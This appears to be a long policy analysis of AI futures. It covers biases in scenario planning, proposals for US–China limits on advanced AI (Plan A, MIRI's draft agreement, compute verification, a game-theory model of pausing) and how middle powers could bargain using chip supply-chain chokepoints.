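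The two groups of forecasters saw different questions, which may explain part of the gap between their estimates. Those who read about Poland had just learned of a way relations could collapse that the others may not have considered, so perhaps the lower estimate was the worse one. But people also make the mistake when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second answer. Scenarios do help, though, by reminding people of causes they have overlooked.

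Because of a related bias, the unpacking effect, people tend to give an event a higher probability once someone lists the ways it could happen. Someone who has just read detailed accounts of nine unusual futures will probably overestimate the probability of all nine. It helps to estimate the probability of a broad class of futures before reading any scenario within it, and to be suspicious if the estimate rises afterwards without new evidence.

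Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help planners by stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but were misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. This is partly because scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem likelier than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. That bias is a problem when judging the two-power race, which is easy to tell as a single chain of events. If nine other branches each had an independent 5% chance, each would look safe to ignore, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 37%.

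The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite mistake in his foreword to a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Pavel and colleagues quote: "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." A possibility that planners haven't thought about seriously seems strange to them, so they assume it won't happen. Schelling's warning is a reason to spend an hour on a possible future before dismissing it, though not a reason to believe in it, since most strange ideas really are improbable.

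### Limited attention

Planners may have time to spend an hour on each branch, but not to study every branch fully, let alone every combination. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying assumptions one at a time and combining them only when a particular combination clearly has special effects. They suggest, from experience in business, that more than six alternative worlds are unwieldy and fewer than three show a lack of creativity.

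Preparing for unlikely futures also takes money and staff from problems that already exist. People often dismiss this concern by arguing that preparing too little for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending. The formula has the same weakness when the possible loss is huge and the probability is a guess. The best protection is to count only the difference that preparation would make. A catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000 with or without a hedge adds nothing to the hedge's planning value. Time spent studying a branch should also count against its planning value.

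### Does scenario planning work?

The evidence that scenario planning works is thin. In *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature asserts that the method is effective but rarely has robust evidence for it. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three used students. Two tested whether scenarios changed people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Participants also rated their decisions as better, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

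Studies of real companies do not settle the question either. Phadnis mentions one that linked scenario planning with faster growth, but companies that are doing well may have more time and money for it. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016) studied four companies and found that participants made decisions more intuitively after scenario planning, which could be good or bad. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), an attempt to automate scenario writing, still describes the evidence on bias as mixed.

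Well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy if they are irrelevant, lack support or have no proper place in the organisation, according to a European Environment Agency review of 52 pieces of research. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) describes managers at an American transport company who had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer feared the scenarios would look like fiction.

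This evidence is a poor basis for expensive decisions, although it does not show that scenario planning fails. Its weakness matters less for cheap decisions. If a scenario reveals a gap that a contract clause could fill, a government can weigh the clause's costs and benefits without proof that scenarios improve judgement in general.

### The test for each branch

A planner can ask of any omitted scenario which decision it would change, which signpost would appear first, and which hedge would require few resources.

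An unlikely future is worth planning for only if it would change a specific decision that somebody can make today, such as where to buy chips or which treaty to sign. The signpost has to appear early enough for someone to act on it. If none does, the planner must either hedge now or accept the risk. Ideally, the hedge would also be useful in other futures and cheap enough that the planner would not regret it if nothing happened.

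A hospital system that depends on one foreign AI model can plan for the supplier's possible withdrawal without knowing whether the cause would be a war, a new law or a bankruptcy. The decision is whether to sign a contract that makes switching difficult. The first signpost could be new limits on foreign customers, and a cheap hedge would be to keep a second model tested and ready.

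## Joint US–China governance of advanced AI

The United States and China could decide to manage the most capable AI together instead of racing to build it. "A deal with China" can mean any of five quite different arrangements:

- **Dialogue:** officials meet regularly and explain their policies. Neither side has to change anything.
- **Incident hotline:** each government can reach the other quickly when something goes wrong, for example when an AI system attacks a foreign network and nobody knows who ordered it.
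- **Parallel restraint:** each government limits its own developers and expects the other to do the same, without inspections. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew most of their short-range nuclear weapons in this way.
- **Verified limit:** both accept a limit, and each can check that the other is keeping to it. The nuclear treaty New START worked like this until Russia suspended it in 2023.
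- **Joint authority:** a shared body makes decisions that bind both countries and perhaps everyone else, including decisions about problems that nobody foresaw at the start.

One arrangement between rivals doesn't necessarily lead to another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for another two decades.

### What exists in late 2026

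So far, the US and Chinese governments have an AI dialogue and an incident channel, both of which the United States announced after a summit between the two countries' leaders, according to Axios. By mid-September, before the summit, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of its agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts differ on what they agreed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in a December article, "The AI arms race has a new front", that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no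 written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

These accounts could all be true, but they describe different things. A guardrail could be almost any limit. Both governments could endorse human control and keep racing, since neither wants to lose control of its own AI. Bessent's version is the most specific, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether a person or an AI had made a decision inside a command post. None of the three accounts includes a limit on how capable AI may become.

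### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified limit is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by a group that includes several authors of *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation written as a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave realistically and cheat when it pays. In 2029 an American president proposes a deal, and China accepts. It then works as follows:

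1. **The two governments take joint control of new chips.** Washington and Beijing order the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply licensed customers only, and both send inspectors.
2. **They find the existing chips.** Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators trace the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
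3. **They move the chips to audited sites.** Each side inspects the other's data centres and installs equipment that shows what the chips are doing.
4. **They set a ceiling on capability.** Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek go on training models, but both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Developers publish their research, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
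5. **They pause at the level of top human experts.** From the mid-2030s, vast numbers of these AIs work inside guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend.
6. **They let superintelligence arrive in 2040.** By then they are confident that the AIs are aligned, and have given them the power to block a coup or an unprovoked nuclear launch.

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The slower path would still feel very fast, because AI would take over most white-collar work and the economy would more than double in some years.

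Plan A is mainly a verified limit, since each government regulates its own companies. But a group of governments called the Consortium decides when to raise the limit and which algorithms are too dangerous to use, and by the 2030s it has much of the power of a joint authority.

### Why the hidden 1.5% sets a deadline

Even if 98.5% of chips are in audited sites, a government could secretly hold the other 1.5%. So few chips would hardly matter in an open race, but the deal's ceiling limits every legal project, so a secret one can slowly catch up and overtake them.

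A Plan A co-author, replying to a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, says that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The co-author puts the chance of such a project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a secret project would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The two governments therefore have that long to solve alignment or find the missing chips.

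The deadline depends heavily on algorithms. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every year, to take an invented rate, then after five years a secret project could train that model with 1/32 as many chips. Plan A relies on additional chips for most of its progress and tries to slow improvements in algorithms, partly because a secret project can copy new algorithms but can't easily get more chips.

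Better technology also shortens the deadline, because a model that needs a giant data centre today may later need only a university's computers. The deal may also collapse before that deadline. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By *AI 2040*'s estimates, political failure is about five times as likely as a successful secret project.

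The figure of 98.5% is hard to check. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up perhaps 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A leaves unaccounted for. But the Chinese government may know about these chips and could declare them. Their share would also fall to about 0.3% by the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the scenario. A more worrying possibility is that a government expecting a deal starts diverting chips a year or two before it signs.

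### Could a better algorithm make chip controls useless?

In a discussion of Plan A's launch, a critic told the AI Futures Project that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on big data centres useless. Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, so everyone would soon know the algorithm. The critic would rather restrict what researchers may share.

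The authors reply that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, and that people have long tried and failed to design AI more like the brain. They are open to tougher restrictions, but worry that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter points out that keeping such an algorithm within the two governments wouldn't save the deal either, because both could then use it in secret.

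Ordinary computers are a smaller danger for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. This argument is fairly convincing for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s. By then, under Plan A, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would be doing research, so past rates of discovery would be a poor guide to future ones.

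### Checking a data centre

An inspector must be able to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or only running a permitted one (inference). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between chips. The operator would commit to a record of the work in advance, so that it couldn't change the record later. Inspectors would then choose random samples of the work, and computers trusted by both sides would repeat those calculations. If the results didn't match, or the record didn't account for all of the chips' time, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. The inspectors would not see customers' data or business secrets.

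*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to Astral Codex Ten, the verification equipment will probably take one or two years. Friedman is more sceptical, and notes that by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is behind schedule. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026) describes the engineers working on this technology as a small group.

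A deal is possible before verification technology is ready, but it would be more expensive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) points out that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With verification tools, the data centres could be turned back on.

Under Plan A, governments would verify inference first and training later. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort into verifying inference. Training is harder to verify, but governments that can verify it don't have to ban it completely.

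Dean and Larsen, who helped write Plan A, have since suggested a more modest approach. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose that companies would log how they use all their compute and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In one example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They admit that the basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

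Monitoring also puts everyone else's privacy at risk. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that if the whole economy runs on AI, a government with physical access to most inference can spy on nearly everything. A Plan A author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use of AI than it currently does.

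### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop the race rather than slow it. They work at MIRI, the institute behind one of the five scenario sets discussed earlier. Their November 2025 draft agreement would create a joint authority from the start, an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first two members.

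| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence around 2040, after a decade of work on alignment | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| Limit | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and approval and monitoring for those above 10²² |
| Chips | Nearly all in audited sites, with the total still growing | No more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored sites |
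| Research | Developers publish it | Governments ban work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Decisions | Governments bargain, and the powerful count for more | The Executive Council decides, and may add members |

The training limit of 10²⁴ calculations is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train, so it would rule out new frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones. The limit of 16 chips fits the training limits well because it would let a small company experiment freely but not secretly train a large model. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

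Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, impose costs on industry, and perhaps leak secrets through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable.

The two plans differ mainly on how long a deal can last. If Plan A's 48% chance of failure in ten years also applied to a halt and stayed the same each decade, a 30-year halt would have only a 14% chance of surviving (0.52³). That is the AI Futures Project's main reason for continuing AI development while the deal holds. But the same figure may not apply to both plans. Plan A involves spreading large numbers of chips around the world and publishing advanced research, which makes cheating more rewarding. A halt would avoid both but require governments to give up more.

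### When a pause is in each country's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to show that whether racing is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Many people think no deal can work because they assume racing is always the best choice.

In one model, two states each choose to pause or race. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets 0. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. In the model, a pause is completely safe.

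A state does better to pause, if its rival also pauses, when:

C > (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

Here r is the 15% risk from racing, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, C must be more than about 1.6. This means leaders must see the gap between defeat and catastrophe as more than about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Someone who expects extinction would easily meet this condition, unless they think defeat by the other superpower is nearly as bad.

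If C is 3, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

When both states pause, each has an even chance of a win worth 1, so its expected payoff is 0.50. If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it also takes on the 15% risk, which lowers its expected payoff to 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33. So a state that expects its rival to pause should pause, and one that expects its rival to race should race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. With these numbers, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause. Verification helps because it makes that belief easier to hold.

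If C were only 1, each side would do better by racing whatever its rival did, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Pausing alone against a racing rival makes sense only if C exceeds about 8.9.

In the model, the weaker country is also less willing to pause, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, the follower will join a pause only once C reaches about 3.6. At a C of 3, the leader would pause and the follower would race. This result fits a plain halt better than Plan A, which gives China, the follower, a reason to join by letting it catch up.

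This simple model has two players and one decision, and it treats each country as a single person. In practice, the outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, AI safety summits and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. This is weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes, and even weaker evidence of what their successors will believe.

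### Dividing the gains

Even if both governments want a deal, they may not find one that both can accept. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make Washington reject it. If the deal kept America well ahead, Beijing would see it as containment. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports similar criticism from people who doubt that China would agree to give up its chance of equality, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them.

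China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that an American lead of a few months in AI would be fatal. A Plan A author accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would make the United States more eager, since whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time, so the best moment may be when each thinks it could lose.

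Plan A also lacks a proper procedure for settling disputes, according to the same critique. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi gives in. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even an unstructured arrangement would be better than a secret race. Still, governments about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would probably want a more reliable way to settle disputes than a phone call between presidents.

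### If the deal breaks down

A failed deal could leave the world in more danger than no deal. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the rules limit AI capabilities. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stacking dry wood next to a fire. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

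Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, within easy reach of the rival's forces. The chips would also stop working unless the rival regularly sent an encrypted permission. If either side cheated, the other could destroy its new chips, returning both to roughly their starting positions.

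Forethought doubts that either country would carry out a threat to destroy the other's data centres for breaking the agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because a government that attacks expects its enemy to strike back. Here, the same fear would discourage China from punishing an American violation, since America would then destroy China's data centres too. To stop America from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the American economy. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies before anyone could stop it.

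Its other suggestion, that governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly, seems better, though software leaks more easily to secret projects. If the approach turned out badly, governments could build more chips, whereas scrapping thousands of existing data centres would be very hard. Forethought is nevertheless sympathetic to Plan A overall, because it thinks the world will have to slow AI down at some point.

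### Countries without a vote

Other countries have very little say in these plans. Astral Codex Ten describes them in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. It adds that even this arrangement is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the risks, and would sanction those that refuse. They would let other powerful states onto the Executive Council but keep it small so that it can act quickly.

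Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have their own interests and leverage. Taiwan's position in a deal would be especially delicate, because the two powers propose to control what its factories make. A nuclear-armed state that refused to join would be much harder to coerce than Canada or Mongolia, whose consent Plan A largely assumes.

The claim that other countries can't do much with AI becomes less true as the plan proceeds. By 2040 in the scenario, according to Forethought, countries other than the United States and China have 45% of the world's compute, more than either of those two. They are unlikely to be satisfied with observer status. A fair reply is that a race would give them even less, since a few companies in one or two countries would probably control everything. But many governments would accept a slowdown and still ask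 for a vote on when it ends.

### Planning value

Friedman reports that Plan A's authors, in their individual estimates, give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. Looser arrangements are more likely, and some preparations are useful for several of them.

The United States and China now have to decide whether to pay for verification before they need it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry, with test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. Plan A puts the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at a few billion dollars. If preparation cost $5 billion and there were a 5% chance that governments would want a verified limit, the spending would pay for itself on average if it cut the cost of that limit by more than $100 billion. Savings of that size seem likely when the alternative is to shut down most of the world's large data centres. The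 equipment would also help companies prove claims about their own models, even without a treaty.

A good early sign would be a written text from the dialogue that includes a measurable quantity, such as the number of chips at a site. A visit by each side's engineers to one of the other's data centres would be even better. Planners would learn very little from another statement about human control. Friedman suggests starting with small steps of this kind, including advance notifications and limited access to civilian sites, and these would be useful even if nothing larger followed.

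Other governments need to prepare for a US–China deal that they had no part in making. A country that buys chips or invites foreign companies to build data centres should ask what would happen if Washington and Beijing decided to license every chip. Its contracts could guarantee continued access to AI under such rules, and it could keep an accurate register of its own chips so that it need not rely on someone else's count. It could also train a few inspectors, because a country that can't check the evidence will have to take the two powers' word for what is happening in their data centres. Middle powers may also want to propose their own limits.

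Timing matters most for countries the deal depends on. Before the two powers sign, the Netherlands can ask for a seat on the council in return for helping to control lithography machines, and Canada can refuse to host data centres that a foreign government has the right to destroy. Once the deal is in force, either country would risk sanctions by saying no. A handful of officials in each country could draft its conditions now.

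## Middle powers bargaining with supply-chain chokepoints

The Netherlands could ask for a seat on a US–China council because it makes machines that both countries need and neither can build. Several other middle powers are in a similar position. In this branch, these countries have no frontier model of their own and use their place in the supply chain to bargain, usually for guaranteed access to the best AI models.

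### What leverage is

Leverage is the harm that a holder can inflict by withholding a supply, minus what the holder itself loses. Both amounts grow only until the target finds a replacement, and a stockpile delays the harm:

leverage = harm per month × (months to replace − months of stockpile) − holder's loss per month × months to replace

If the target's stockpile lasts longer than it takes to replace the restricted supply, the target suffers no harm and the country imposing the restriction loses money. Even a target facing serious harm will give in only if meeting the demand would harm it less. The same leverage might therefore win a modest promise but not a large one.

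A large market share is a chokepoint only if other producers can't quickly replace the supply. A country that made 80% of the world's office chairs would have almost no leverage, because factories elsewhere would fill the gap within months. China is the largest producer of raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea have purified about 69% of the silicon China uses, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). The chokepoint here is purification, which is harder to replace because it takes more skill.

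Having a chokepoint company in the country doesn't give the government control of the chokepoint. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where companies have their headquarters from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. To withhold a product, either government would still need the legal power to stop a private company from selling it.

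### Three chokepoints

The replacement times in this table are rough guesses, because nobody has yet had to replace the whole supply of any of these products.

| | Dutch lithography machines | Korean high-bandwidth memory | Japanese chip materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | None for extreme ultraviolet machines; Nikon and Canon for some older types | Micron, in the United States | Several countries for ordinary grades, very few for the most advanced |
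| Time to replace | Ten years or more | Two to four years | One to five years, depending on the material |
| Who else can limit its use | The United States and Germany | The United States | The United States |

ASML's best lithography machines make extreme ultraviolet light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, then direct the light with German mirrors that a speck of tin would ruin. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article saying that getting this to work even once took decades of research.

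If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling new machines, it would cause harm only slowly, because chip factories would keep using the ones they have. Withholding spare parts and repairs would work much faster. But ASML's main customers are TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so a Dutch embargo would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, two of the countries the Netherlands would most want on its side, before it hurt the United States.

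The Dutch government also doesn't fully control who can buy the machines. American pressure already keeps ASML from selling its best ones to China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the restrictions to an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet machines, and to servicing equipment already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that lawmakers hope to attach the bill to the annual defence act and pass it before the holidays. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%.

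The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act an unacceptable overreach. The Dutch parliament has written to the US Congress to object, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). If the bill passes anyway, that will be good evidence that the Dutch have less leverage than their monopoly suggests.

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). South Korea therefore has a chokepoint only if both of its companies stop selling, because either would take the other's customers. Samsung's share had been 21% a quarter earlier, and it rose while SK Hynix was struggling to get its newest memory approved, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스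 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The delay also shows how hard this memory is to make, even for the market leader.

A short embargo might cost South Korea surprisingly little. The bank Bernstein estimates Samsung and SK Hynix sold about $16 billion of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter. Their sales of all working memory, including high-bandwidth memory, came to about $128 billion, according to figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). So only about 13% of those sales would be directly at stake. Ordinary memory is also scarce, and SK Hynix switched some production to it during the delay.

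The longer-term cost would be greater, because customers who could no longer trust their long-term agreements with SK Hynix would probably pay Micron to expand. SK Hynix has such agreements with 14 major customers and had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*).

Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. It used the rule in December 2024 to restrict sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to China. American rules can stop a company from selling to China but can't easily force it to sell to the United States, so South Korea has more freedom to withhold its memory from American buyers than to sell it to Chinese ones.

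**Materials.** Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in advanced processor packages. Some of these materials spoil within months, so customers can't stockpile much of them.

In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Liu recounts that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A country that withholds a seemingly irreplaceable material may therefore lose its chokepoint as buyers develop other sources, although the most advanced grades would be harder to copy.

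### Carnegie's four worlds

The value of a bargain over access depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the possibilities by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
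|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens the standing of middle powers. This is clearest in Chokepoint World, where one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy. The US government has the power to restrict these systems, and their hacking and military abilities give it a motive to do so. A middle power with no leverage would have to hope for American goodwill.

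In Tiered Access, leverage could move a country into a better tier. Slow progress would give it more time to negotiate, but also give the United States more time to find another supplier. In Transform or Die, good models are cheap, so nobody needs American permission to have one. Middle powers would do better to bargain for the chips to run them, though reorganising companies and public services quickly enough would be harder. Leverage is least useful in Adopt for Advantage, where countries gain mainly by using widely available AI well.

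Late 2026 seems to fall between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. Progress is fast, but the best open models are only months behind. The pace of progress and the size of this gap are also linked, since heavy spending on compute could increase both.

A middle power's bargaining position also depends on what the superpowers want. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that if they treat AI as a weapon, a middle power must be both useful to its patron and trustworthy, with secure data centres and strict export controls. If they treat AI more like oil, a country with a steady income can buy it. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its models and China sells freely. A country that chose the cheaper Chinese systems might later need American ones for its security.

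### Two plans for winning access

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, set out a bargaining strategy in an interview recorded in June, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026):

1. Build data centres quickly and rent them to American AI companies. In return, the companies promise that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country.
2. Sign the deals with companies instead of with Washington. If the government later tries to cut off access, the companies will lobby against it to protect their investments.
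3. Screen foreign investment, so that foreign buyers don't acquire valuable factories before anyone at home realises what they are worth.
4. Modernise those factories to work closely with AI. Otherwise the United States will rebuild the same capacity at home.

Leicht reserves explicit threats for a more drastic plan, in which middle powers build a frontier model together. They would threaten to slow or divert shipments of Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory until Washington let them buy enough chips.

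Forethought's plan relies on threats from the start. Middle powers would help the United States beat China in return for the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States broke the deal once it had superintelligence.

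In the second stage, middle powers would demand limits on how American systems may be used. The most important limit is that a superintelligence must refuse to help the United States (or China) crush other countries. The middle powers could start by asking to see the rules that govern how AI behaves in the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

Both plans assume that the United States needs its allies. It does need their components, but how much it would concede in return for their help depends on how close its race with China is. If the United States were years ahead, it could do without much of that help. If China were ahead, access to American models would be a smaller reward for helping. Forethought thinks it is unclear which country will develop superintelligence first, and middle powers have the most to gain if American leaders also think the outcome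 is uncertain.

A threat to switch to China is harder to believe. ASML can't sell its best machines there without a confrontation with Washington, and European and Asian allies would be helping a country that many of them want the United States to protect them from. Forethought concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians now consider. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, so a middle power can already use them without changing sides. As long as these open models keep up, they offer a modest alternative to American AI and reduce the need for the threat, but Leicht expects them to fall further behind.

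Promises of access may not last. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues against the idea that America should supply the models and Europe the factories. She argues that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that a factory running on one company's model and cloud soon has none. She also thinks long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. European businesses expected app stores to treat them fairly because the stores needed apps, but the two stores had 2 million apps to choose from. Even FAI's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which urges middle powers to adopt imported AI, treats how to guarantee access as an open question.

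Leicht answers that AI companies would defend their foreign customers. This is plausible, since they want the revenue, but in June 2026 the US government still made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its best models, before relenting within weeks. Caffarra's argument is strongest against deep integration with a single supplier, and weaker against a country that keeps its contracts short, has a second model ready and makes something the United States can't replace.

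Forethought doubts that the limits in its second stage could be made binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, which means permanently giving up political and military power to a machine. Checking this would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting a piece of software. American voters might reasonably reject such an arrangement. Access seems a much more realistic demand, because granting it requires the United States to give up less and earns its companies money.

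### A threat by three countries

Suppose three countries make the world's entire supply of a component for AI chips, and threaten to withhold it. All the numbers are invented. The target would lose €10 billion a month without the component and would need 18 months to make its own. The coalition would lose €2 billion a month in sales.

One of the three makes 30% of the supply. If it keeps selling when the other two stop, the target can save its chips for the most valuable work and loses only €5 billion a month. The member that keeps selling already knows how to make the component, so it can expand to fill the whole gap in six months. The other two together lose €1.4 billion a month.

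| Situation (billions of euros) | Harm to the target | Coalition's loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three withhold | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| All three withhold, but the target has a six-month stockpile | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| One member defects | 30 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| One member defects and the target has the stockpile | 0 | 8.4 | −8.4 |

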